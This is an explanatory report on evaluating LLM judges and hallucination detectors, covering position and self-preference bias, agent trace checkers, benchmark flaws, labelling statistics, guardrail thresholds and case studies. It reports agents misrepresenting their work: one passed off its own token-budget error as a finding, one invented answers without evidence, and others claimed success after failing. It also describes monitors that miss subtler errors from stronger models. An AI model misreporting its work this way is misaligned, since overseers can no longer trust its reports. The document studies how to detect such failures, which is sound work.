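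The order of the answers can also affect a judge's verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order in 1,120 pairs. The verdicts were inconsistent in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen3 model and 76% for a small Llama 3 model. Stronger judges are more consistent. Among 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested this way, the median inconsistency rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench.

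Judges can favour either the first or the second answer they see. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model's verdict on pairs of summaries changed with their order in 329 cases, and in 273 of those it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 such cases and chose whichever came first in only one.

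Zarei and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Their judges tended to favour whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. With the article at the top, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first, in both orders, for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. With the article at the bottom, the figures were 7% and 25.5%. The pattern held in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout.

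The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and to count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the cost and can leave many pairs undecided. Zarei and colleagues tried to make the verdicts more consistent by having the judge assess four criteria separately, write an analysis of each summary first, and answer "equal" if it saw no difference. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the order changed the verdict.

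| Judge | Simple choice, article first | Simple choice, article last | With all three changes, article first | With all three changes, article last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 46% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27% | 49% | 18% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 25% | 24% | 11% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% | 33% | 18% | 13% |

The paper's headline reduction of 44% to 65% compares the full method with separate criteria alone, which often made judges less consistent. Compared with a simple choice, the gain is smaller for some judges, and GPT-4o-mini got worse when the article came first. Adding only the "equal" option to the simple choice increased order dependence in six of eight settings. The full method also picks a winner less often. The same summary won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and most of the rest were judged "equal" both times. "Equal" may be the right answer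 for summaries this similar, but the study had no human labels to check this.

A judge model can be consistent and still be biased. When Norman and colleagues gave the small model Qwen 3 8B the same questions repeatedly, it scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency. Yet it picked one of the two positions 69% of the time, repeating the same bias on every run.

### Preference for the judge's own output

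Developers often let a model check its own work, which is risky if the model rates that work too highly. But a model can prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so researchers need tasks with known answers to tell whether the preference is justified.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but mostly where those answers were actually better. Harmful self-preference was concentrated on questions the judge had itself got wrong.

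Pombal and colleagues asked 12 models whether programs written by each of them would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was right on 97% of the tests overall, but it wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as failing code by unrelated models. Differences in difficulty did not explain the pattern, because the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups of similar difficulty. On medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than a panel of judges did, after allowing for its general strictness, which could change the ranking of closely matched models.

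Other judges underrate themselves. In *UDA* (2025), the measured bias ranged from −38% to +90% across judges on one dataset.

Some of the bias that earlier studies measured in judges towards their own answers was probably guessing. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and will sometimes pick its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35%, only 6.5 percentage points higher than for the substitutes. A Qwen 2.5 model favoured the substitutes over its own answers. About half of the earlier results the researchers re-examined lost statistical significance.

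The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family for judging, but notes that some bias may remain because models share so much training data. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. Judges also showed much less self-preference when they scored with a rubric than when they chose between two responses. Rubric criteria that describe a fault ("the reply omits the deadline") were more vulnerable to self-preference than those that describe a merit. It also helped to drop the criteria on which judges disagreed.

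The evidence is mixed on whether it helps for the judge to reason before giving its verdict. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this with their control. More reasoning also did not help in Pombal and colleagues' test of instruction-following.

### Small trained judges

These precautions multiply the number of calls. Comparing two answers on four separate criteria in both orders takes eight calls, and a panel of five judges raises that to 40. That is affordable for a test before release but not for every reply in a busy product, so companies sell smaller models trained to judge.

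Patronus AI's Glider is a retrained version of Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Glider applies whatever criterion the customer writes, whereas Patronus AI's Lynx checks only for hallucinations. Glider also highlights the words that mattered most to its verdict. Patronus AI trained it on synthetic examples from many subjects. *GLIDER* (2024) reports that it outperformed GPT-4o-mini and models 17 times its size. The highlighting improved both its accuracy and its explanations.

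Galileo's Luna-2 saves computation by using one small language model for all the criteria, with a small trained add-on for each. It also gives its verdict as a single token instead of a written explanation, which is faster but doesn't show a reviewer what was wrong. Galileo claims accuracy similar to that of large-model judges at less than an eightieth of the cost and a twentieth of the delay.

Small judges need the same calibration as large ones, because size alone is a poor guide to bias. Of the 21 general-purpose judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest bias toward one position, but GPT-5.4-mini had a weaker bias than the full GPT-5.4.

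### Finding the faulty step in an agent's trace

In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues describe how it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The result would look plausible to a judge that read only the report, but the trace shows that the token budget was too low.

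*TRAIL* (2025) is Patronus AI's benchmark for testing how well a checker finds such errors. It contains 148 traces with 841 errors that people marked and classified into more than 20 types, including poor planning, misuse of tools, faulty reasoning, exhausted resources and ignored instructions. The traces come from agents that research questions on the web and agents that fix software. A checker must name the type of each error and the step where it occurred, which is usually a single model call or tool call.

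*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores at release with newer ones. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells the tool in the last row.

| Checker | Research: right step | Research: right step and type | Software: right step | Software: right step and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best at release in 2025 | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
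| GPT-5.4, reading the whole trace | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| AgentCompass, a multi-stage tool | 65.7% | 23.9% | 25.0% | 5.1% |
| Deepchecks' tool, using GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

GPT-5.4 did far better inside Deepchecks' tool than alone, which suggests that the difficulty comes mostly from reading a long trace all at once. Nearly a quarter of the software traces were too long to fit into GPT-5.4's input. The tool judges each model call and tool call separately, then assesses the whole run for faults such as repeated failed attempts or missing evidence.

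One trace shows why it judges both single steps and whole runs. An agent had to find two airflow (CFM) figures in a YouTube video. It repeatedly called a scrolling tool with invalid arguments, never found the figures, and answered "1325, 1250" anyway. Judging single steps revealed the invalid calls, but it took a judgment of the whole run to reveal that the agent had no evidence for its answer. The judge of the final step gave that step a low score, but its explanation included the claim that the answer "correctly represents the CFM values", apparently because nothing in that step showed that the agent had invented them.

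The scores in the table need some caution. Madvil and colleagues define them as shares of the errors that a checker reported, so a checker could score well and still miss many errors. The human labels are also inconsistent. In one trace, an agent made the same invalid tool call in four consecutive steps, and the annotators blamed the tool call in the first two and the model call in the next two. A checker that consistently blamed the model would lose marks on two of the four steps.

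Patronus AI sells its own trace checker, Percival, which it launched in 2025. According to the company, Percival reads a trace, identifies more than 20 types of failure, and suggests changes to the agent's prompts. It also stores earlier errors and feedback to adapt to each customer's agent. The suggestions help only if Percival diagnoses the failure correctly, since changing a prompt won't fix a broken tool.

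A checker must also combine its verdicts on individual steps into one verdict on the whole trace. By default, Deepchecks' tool fails a trace if any step fails. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of good steps, independently of one another, the tool would fail about 64% of faultless 50-step traces. It can instead fail a trace only when the share of failing steps passes a limit, but then it might pass a trace with a single disastrous command, such as deleting the wrong folder. Madvil and colleagues suggest weighting errors by severity and by their effect on the outcome, but leave that for future work.

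## Testing whether a detector works

Published accuracy figures for detectors mostly come from benchmarks, which are sets of labelled outputs. A detector can score well because it works, but also because the bad outputs in the benchmark were easy to recognise for a reason that won't hold in a real product, or because the labels were wrong, as some were in Patronus AI's agent traces.

### RAGTruth

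*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of 17,790 answers that models wrote from documents without anyone asking them to make mistakes. Six models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) each did the same 2,965 tasks. They answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from structured data and customer reviews. Two people marked the hallucinated words in each answer, and a third reviewed large differences between their markings. In one example, the source gives 24 to 30 weeks of pregnancy as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures, but the model's answer gives 20 to 32 weeks.

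About 43% of the answers contain a hallucination, but the rate depends on the task (69% for business descriptions, 29% for answers to questions) and on the model (14% for GPT-4, 66% for Mistral). Based on the counts that Niu and colleagues published, a program given only the task and the name of the model, without the text of the answer, would have an AUROC of about 0.84 on the whole benchmark. On questions and summaries alone, the model's name would be enough for about 0.74. A trained detector might learn to recognise the models by their style, so its score for one model and one task is more informative than its score for all of them together.

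The six models that produced RAGTruth's answers are long out of date, but researchers still use the dataset, for instance in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). *LUMINA* (2025) used it and also tested on newer answers from Llama 3 8B, which another team had labelled.

### Answers written to be wrong

Finding natural mistakes takes a lot of labelling. For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) produced most of the mistakes on purpose. They gave ChatGPT a question, a passage and the right answer, and told it to write a wrong answer that sounded plausible. It wrote two wrong answers to each question and then chose the more convincing one. One question was about the political party of the man who opened a certain concert hall. The right answer was "Conservative", and ChatGPT wrote "Labour Party".

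The method is cheap and pairs each right answer with a wrong one. But the right answers come from an existing dataset and the wrong ones all come from ChatGPT, so a detector can score well by recognizing ChatGPT's writing without checking whether the answer is correct. ChatGPT's instructions also allow a wrong answer to be about five words longer than the right one, which is a large difference when the right answer is one word.

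### A test of the benchmarks, and its own faults

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined how much of detectors' reported success comes from flaws of this kind. They tested 22 methods, most of which read a model's activations, on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and a few of the methods on eleven other models. Their control was a simple score that compares an answer's wording with the reference answer's and uses no information from inside the model. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Their own probe, DRIFT, which reads how activations change from layer to layer, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

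One paper concludes that flawed benchmarks explain much of the field's apparent progress. According to its summary, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which is close to guessing. Two supervised probes, DRIFT and the older SAPLMA, reached about 0.91 on HaluBench.

DRIFT's fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is good evidence that high scores on HaluEval mean little. The control's 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the control needs the reference answer, which no detector has in a working product. HaluEval uses the right answer as the reference, so the right answer always matches perfectly and a wrong one almost never does. Hussain and Kantarcioglu reply, in effect, that a detector has the reference too, because HaluEval puts the right and wrong answers in the same prompt. But in their main test, Li, Cheng and colleagues gave the model only one of the two answers, chosen at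 random. The shared prompt seems to come from the way *PARALLAX* used the dataset.

The HaluBench result has a similar problem. Ravi and colleagues got most of the benchmark's wrong answers from HaluEval or by having GPT-4o alter existing answers, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the answers as freely generated. Like Lynx, the two probes may therefore get part of their score from recognising such answers. The control scored 0.77 on HaluBench, higher than on two of the four datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu consider flawed, although one of their diagrams shows this score as about 0.50.

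The RAGTruth result is the hardest to interpret. The paper's table includes two scores outside the stated range, 0.78 for a method that compares activations across ten sampled answers and 0.39 for a probe called PRISM. More importantly, none of the twelve tested models wrote the answers in RAGTruth. Either Llama 3.3 was given answers by older models, or it generated new answers, to which the human labels don't apply. Mismatched labels would explain scores near 0.5. Using older models' answers would not explain them very well, because Obeso and colleagues found that probes lose little accuracy on another model's text. If the sample mixed answers from the six older models, a probe could also have beaten chance just by recognising which model wrote each answer.

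The sample was also small, with 500 answers, 153 of them failures. The paper describes holding out a fifth of each dataset for testing, which would leave about 31 failures and 69 good answers. On a test set that size, a detector that guesses at random would score between 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests.

### Models tested on their own answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. It tested each model's detectors on answers that model had written, which GPT-4o-mini labelled by comparing them with reference answers. On RAGTruth, several detectors did much better than in *PARALLAX*.

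| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth, PARALLAX | AUROC on RAGTruth, OpenHalDet, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.46 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| MIND | 0.51 | 0.63 to 0.84 |
| PRISM | 0.39 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.49 | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT with an entailment model | 0.54 | 0.61 to 0.71 |

It therefore seems wrong to conclude that activations carry almost no signal on RAGTruth. But the two studies differ in more than who wrote the answers. A language model produced the labels in *OpenHalDet*, and another model's activations may predict such labels more easily than human ones. MIND was also trained on some labelled examples, although it was designed to work without them.

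No type of detector was best in every test. With Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.93 on calls to software tools but only 0.67 on news summaries. Access to a model's internals raised the best scores more than the typical ones. With Llama 3.2 3B, the average score was 0.659 for detectors that read activations, 0.665 for those that use token probabilities and 0.661 for those that see only text. Detectors that sample several answers took the most computing time, and on some tasks they were no more accurate than faster ones.

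### The same marks under different metrics

Belikova and Rykov compared the benchmarks and found that they differ in three main ways. First, some benchmarks collect errors that occur naturally, as RAGTruth does. In others, the makers provoke errors by withholding a document the model needs, or write them on purpose, as in HaluEval. Second, some benchmarks label an answer only as good or bad, while others separate contradictions from unsupported additions or use a long list of error types. Third, the label may apply to a whole answer, a claim or a stretch of words. This choice alone can change a score greatly. A detector that Niu and colleagues trained on RAGTruth had an F1 of 0.79 for finding faulty answers and 0.53 for finding the faulty words in them.

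When detectors mark words, the score also depends on how the metric treats boundaries. In the ultrasound example, the human label covers "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". If a detector marks only "20 and 32 weeks", it has found the error, but its score could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the metric.

Belikova and Rykov measured this effect on Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark in which about eleven people marked each answer. They treated one person's marks as a detector's output and combined the others' marks into the reference. The last column of the table gives the average over 376 cases in which the single person's marks lay inside the reference.

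| Metric | What counts | Ultrasound example | Average on Mu-SHROOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | Only identical boundaries | 0 | 0.03 |
| Character IoU | Shared characters, as a share of all characters marked by either side | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Character F1 | Precision and recall, counted in characters | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Span Coverage F1 | Any mark that lies wholly inside a reference mark | 1 | 1.00 |

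Belikova and Rykov proposed Span Coverage F1, which suits cases where a shorter mark is just as useful. However, marking a single character in each faulty region scored a perfect 1.00 while covering only 3% of the faulty text, so they recommend reporting an overlap metric alongside it.

All three studies suggest that a detector's score on one benchmark may not hold elsewhere. In *PARALLAX*, a DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 there and 0.52 on RAGTruth. In *OpenHalDet*, the best detector changed with the task and the model. Belikova and Rykov warn that success on errors written on purpose may not carry over to natural ones. A team therefore has to test a detector on its own product's outputs to know how well it will work there.

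### Drawing and labelling a sample

The sample should be a random draw from the product's logs, because prompts that developers make up are probably tidier than those of real users. It should also come from the model version now in use. If the product does several jobs, the sample should include enough answers from each job to score the detector on it separately.

Before anyone labels, the team has to decide what counts as a failure. These are possible rules for a product that answers from documents.

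| Case | Rule |
|---|---|
| The answer adds a true fact that the documents lack | Failure, tagged "true anyway" |
| A data field is empty, and the answer treats it as "no" | Failure, tagged "empty field" |
| The answer repeats a mistake in the documents | Good output, because the test is of faithfulness |
| The system declines to answer | Failure only if the documents contain the answer |

The first two rules follow RAGTruth, which uses similar tags. If a team later decides to allow true additions, it can use the tags to recalculate its scores without relabelling everything.

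Two people should label the same answers separately, at least for part of the sample. If they often disagree, the rules are probably unclear, and the team should rewrite them before labelling the rest. As with a judge, Cohen's kappa is a better measure than simple agreement. The RAGTruth labellers agreed on 91.8% of answers. With 43% of answers failing, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83. If each labeller had marked only 5% of answers as failures, the same agreement would give a kappa of about 0.14.

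Even a few wrong labels can make a good detector look bad. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are failures, and the labellers catch them all but also mark 19 (2%) of the good answers as failures. A perfect detector would flag only 50 of the 69 labelled failures, so its measured recall would be 72%. A third person should therefore review the answers on which the detector and the labels disagree, without knowing which verdict came from the detector. The reviewer should also see some answers on which the two agree, because if they reviewed only disagreements, every correction to the labels would favour the detector.

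### Held-out data and trivial baselines

The team needs separate sets of labelled answers for adjusting the detector and for the final test, as it does when calibrating a judge. Answers based on the same document belong in the same set, because a trained detector may memorise the document. RAGTruth has six answers for each task, and Niu and colleagues kept each task's answers together when they held out 450 tasks for testing.

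The team should also run four simple programs on the held-out answers. One flags everything, one flags nothing, one flags the longest answers, and one flags those that share the fewest words with the source. A detector that doesn't clearly beat all four is not worth paying for.

RAGTruth tested how well GPT-4 Turbo could find hallucinations in business descriptions when prompted to do so. The model had a recall of 100% and a precision of 64%, for an F1 of 78%. It was probably flagging nearly every description, because a program that flags all of them would also have a recall of 100%, and its precision would equal the share of descriptions that contain hallucinations, which is 69% in the benchmark as a whole.

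### How many failures are enough

Any score from a sample is an estimate. For a share *p* measured on *n* cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For recall, *n* is the number of failures in the sample, which is usually far smaller than the number of answers. If a detector catches 40 of 50 failures, its measured recall is 80% and the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 11 percentage points, so the true recall could easily be 70% or 90%. Halving the margin requires four times as many failures.

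| Failures in the sample | Margin around a recall of 80% | Answers to label if 5% are failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 1,000 |
| 200 | ±5.5 points | 4,000 |
| 800 | ±2.8 points | 16,000 |

The false positive rate is easier to measure, because good outputs are plentiful. A rate of 10% measured on 950 good answers has a margin of error of about 2 points. The formula fails near 0% and 100%. If a detector catches all 50 failures, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a detector with a true recall of 94% would also catch all 50 about one time in twenty.

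Labelling 4,000 answers takes a long time, so a team may prefer to label a sample of the flagged answers and a sample of the rest. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 answers. Staff label 200 of the flagged answers and find 60 failures, which implies about 300 among all the flagged answers. They also label 400 of the 9,000 answers that passed and find 4 failures, which implies about 90 missed failures. The estimated recall is 300 / (300 + 90), or 77%. This took only 600 labels, but the estimate of 90 is based on just four failures. The real number could be anywhere from about 25 to 230, which puts recall between 57% and 92%. Labelling more of the answers that passed would narrow that range the most. If staff label only flagged answers, they can measure precision but not recall.

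To compare two detectors, a team should run both on the same answers and look at the failures that only one of them catches. Suppose detector A catches 160 of 200 failures and detector B catches 170. If B catches 14 that A misses, and A catches 4 that B misses, two equally good detectors would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. If the numbers are 30 and 20, B still leads by 10 failures, but two equally good detectors would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time.

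## Setting up a detector in a working product

Once a team has measured a detector on its own product's answers, it can estimate how many correct and false flags to expect each day. In an invented example, a company's support assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, and 500 of them (5%) contain a hallucination. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate would catch 400 hallucinations a day, miss 100 and wrongly flag 950 of the 9,500 good answers. Only 400 of its 1,350 flags, about 30%, would be right.

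### Which answers to check

Some answers contain no facts to check. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, a detector that first sorts prompts by whether their answers need fact-checking. It checks the answer to "When was Einstein born?" but skips requests for poems or help with code. If 3,000 of the assistant's answers were greetings and other small talk, skipping them would remove about 300 false flags and no correct ones, raising the share of correct flags from 30% to 38%.

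A guardrail has to check every answer it might need to stop, but monitoring needs only a sample. Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps* describes running an LLM judge on a sample of live traffic and simple code checks on every trace. Braintrust's *Best hallucination detection tools for LLM applications (2026)* advises most teams to start with monitoring and pre-release tests, and to add guardrails only where a wrong answer could do real harm. This advice suits Braintrust's business, since it sells testing and monitoring but no blocking, but it also makes sense because a guardrail can block many good answers.

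Suppose the team monitors a random 500 answers a day. The detector will flag about 13.5% of them, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If *f* is the flagged share, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, the hallucination rate is

*b* = (*f* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*) = (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05.

If the hallucination rate doubled to 10%, the flagged share would rise only to 17%, because many flags are false alarms. One day's sample could easily miss that increase, but a week's sample, with a margin of error of about 1 point, would show it.

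### Where to set the threshold

AWS suggests a minimum grounding score of 0.7 as a starting point for conversational products. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which no supplier can know. Here is how the example detector might perform at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 200 | 285 | 51% |
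| Medium | 400 | 100 | 950 | 30% |
| Low | 450 | 50 | 2,375 | 16% |

Suppose a false alarm costs the company $1, because a customer has to wait for a person, and a missed hallucination costs $10. Not counting the cost of handling correct flags, the errors would cost $2,285 a day at the high threshold, $1,950 at the medium one and $2,875 at the low one. With no detector, they would cost $5,000 a day.

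The medium threshold gives 100 fewer misses than the high one but 665 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 7 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is more than about 29 times as bad, the low threshold is the best of the three. Above about 143 times, the best option would be to hold back every answer, and the company should probably not use the assistant for that job.

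*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compared policies for guarding coding agents on 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The penalty was 1 point for a false alarm and 50 for letting through an action that the guard should have blocked. The policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a person.

### What to do with a flagged answer

| Response | Effect on the 400 hallucinations | Effect on the 950 good answers |
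|---|---|---|
| Block and show a standard message | The customer gets no answer | The customer gets no answer |
| Rewrite and check again | Many improve | Some may get worse |
| Show with a warning | The customer sees them but may be careful | The customer may distrust them |
| Pass to a person | The person corrects those they notice | The customer waits longer |

NVIDIA describes a support assistant that uses Cleanlab's TLM as a guardrail. When TLM's score for a response is too low, the assistant apologises and says it can't help, or hands the conversation to a human agent.

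Rewriting an output lets the conversation continue, but the new text also needs to be checked. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that rewriting on its servers succeeded 96.9% of the time, according to its own model-based scores. Of the failed attempts, 12.4% made the text worse. Showing a warning takes the least work, but when 70% of warnings are wrong, customers will probably learn to ignore them.

Human review is expensive. At two minutes each, 1,350 flags a day would take 45 hours, or about six people's work. Reviewers also get tired. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the guard sent this reviewer every action, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%. The fatigue curve is an assumption,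 so these percentages don't predict a real team's results, but limiting the queue seems sensible.

When people can review only a limited number of cases, the order of those cases matters a great deal. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that report success when they have failed. For the same number of human reviews, its detectors found four to eight times as many of these failures as the best LLM judge, because LLM judges tended to treat an agent's confident wording as evidence that it had finished the task.

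### Adding a second, slower check

Better checks tend to be slower and more expensive. When Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built its own hallucination detector, it rejected methods that regenerate the answer because they often multiply costs by five to ten. It also found that small judge models began to fail on long, complex material, so it chose a large one.

In two-stage checking, a fast detector screens every answer, and a slower one checks only the answers that the fast one flags. For example, the slower detector might catch 90% of the hallucinations it checks and wrongly label 20% of the good answers it checks as hallucinations.

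| Set-up | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right | Slow checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium threshold, no second check | 400 | 100 | 950 | 30% | 0 |
| Medium threshold, then slow check | 360 | 140 | 190 | 65% | 1,350 |
| Low threshold, then slow check | 405 | 95 | 475 | 46% | 2,825 |

The slow check removes 760 false alarms, but it also clears 40 real hallucinations and can't recover the 100 that the first check missed. So a team that adds a second check should usually lower the first check's threshold. The last row has fewer errors of both kinds than the first row, and with the same costs as before, its errors cost $1,425 a day instead of $1,950.

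The slow checks add little to the bill. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) puts the price of checking 1,000 claims with GPT-6 Astra at $8.93, so 2,825 checks would cost about $25 a day at one claim per answer. The delay may matter more, because with tools similar to those vLLM describes, about 28% of customers would wait several seconds longer. vLLM gives 76 to 162 milliseconds for HaluGate and 2 to 5 seconds for GPT-4 as a judge.

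The first check can be very simple. *RAGScope* (2026) describes one based on word overlap between the answer and the source. It took about 6 milliseconds per answer on an ordinary processor, compared with 223 for Vectara's HHEM, and its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.80, compared with HHEM's 0.66. The AUROC is weak evidence of quality, because a detector could score even higher on the full benchmark just by recognising the task and the answering model.

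Some systems instead refer a case to another checker when the first detector is unsure. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that when a content filter referred the least confident half of its cases elsewhere, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. This works only if the detector tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for the chatbot company CustomGPT.ai, tested a cheap classifier called Jev that referred its less confident verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. On 495 claims, the combination was about as accurate as Astra alone and cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims. However, it accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra alone accepted 14.1%. Referring a similar share of claims at random was also about as accurate, so most of the saving came from using Astra less.

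A third design runs two detectors on every answer and flags it if either finds a problem. If each missed 20% of hallucinations independently, both would miss 4%, or 20 a day. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) relies on this kind of multiplication in its design for layered checks. But detectors tend to fail on the same cases. Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 claims, about three times as many as independent errors would produce.

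### Checking while the model writes

Many products show an answer as the model writes it, so a guardrail that waits for the end causes a noticeable delay. NVIDIA's guardrail software can check the answer in chunks of 200 tokens instead. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, because a sentence may run across the boundary. By default, the user sees each chunk before the check. If the check finds a problem, the answer stops, but the user has already seen the bad part. The answer also stops if the check hits an error.

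AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes the opposite default, in which Bedrock holds back each chunk until it passes the checks. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a library that by default waits for all checks to finish before showing anything. Developers can change the setting in all three products, and they need to know which setting is in use.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay by checking each sentence while the model writes the next one. Its filter for harmful content caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. Filters designed for complete answers did much worse when run on every partial answer. On the paper's own dataset, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of safe answers at some point and Qwen3Guard flagged 45%.

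False alarms add up over repeated checks, as they do over the steps of an agent's trace. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of good sentences could interrupt about 18% of good twenty-sentence answers.

### What DoorDash built

The American delivery company DoorDash has published three accounts of checks it built for itself. The first, *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024), describes a chatbot that answers couriers' questions from help articles. DoorDash first tried a sophisticated guardrail model, but it was too slow and expensive. The replacement compares each answer with passages from the articles and lets close matches through. A language model checks the remaining answers for grounding, coherence and compliance with company policy.

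DoorDash reports that the guardrail cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. The company doesn't give the original rates or the number of good answers blocked. The similarity check could presumably pass an answer that copies an article but changes a number. Delay remained a problem because a failed answer may need rewriting and another check. The team suggests handing some of these conversations to human agents.

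The second system, SafeChat, checks messages between couriers and customers for abuse. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes an early version with three stages. A free moderation service with a very low threshold cleared about 90% of messages, a cheap language model examined the rest, and a more precise one judged any that still looked suspicious. After several months, DoorDash used about 10 million results to train its own first-stage model, which now handles 99.8% of messages on its own. Most checks take under 0.3 seconds, but suspicious messages can take up to 3 seconds.

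DoorDash tested parts of SafeChat on live traffic before letting them act. An outside image filter ran for two weeks without acting, and staff found so many false positives that the company chose another. The voice filter was tested the same way until reviewers found it reliable. The response now ranges from censoring a message to suspending a user after human review, depending on severity. Pereira reports a 50% fall in less severe incidents since launch but gives no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

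In the third account, DoorDash removed a cause of hallucinations. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a support chatbot that misread data fields and suggested policies that didn't exist. The team calibrated an LLM judge against human labels and used it to grade conversations with simulated customers. They suspected that the chatbot was getting too much raw data, and tried dozens of ways to condense it. Hallucinations fell by 90% in the simulations, and the company says the improvement carried over to real conversations.

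If a similar improvement cut hallucinations in the example from 500 a day to 50, the detector at its medium threshold would catch 40 of them and wrongly flag 995 good answers, so only 4% of its flags would be right. Its errors would cost $1,095 a day, compared with $500 a day without the guardrail.

### How a detector decays

A detector can also get worse without any change to its code if the model it checks becomes stronger. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check mathematics answers from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes without giving it the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. They attribute this to stronger models making subtler mistakes.

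Suppose the company upgrades its assistant, which halves hallucinations to 250 a day but also halves the detector's recall to 40%. The detector now misses 150 hallucinations a day, up from 100 before the upgrade. Yet daily flags fall from 1,350 to 1,075, which looks like an improvement.

When Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a Qwen model on corrected versions of the answers that a checker had rejected, the checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, but it shows how misleading a monitoring chart can be when all its figures come from one detector. A stronger checker, GPT-4.1, missed only about 5% of wrong answers on harder problems, but it also rejected some correct ones, flagging 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong.

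If the documents go out of date, a faithfulness check will pass answers that repeat the old information, so the first sign may be customer complaints. If customers start writing in a new language or asking about a new product, the detector may flag more of the answers they get, and reviewers may find that more of those flags are wrong. If flags jump on the day someone edits the assistant's prompt, the edit is probably the cause.

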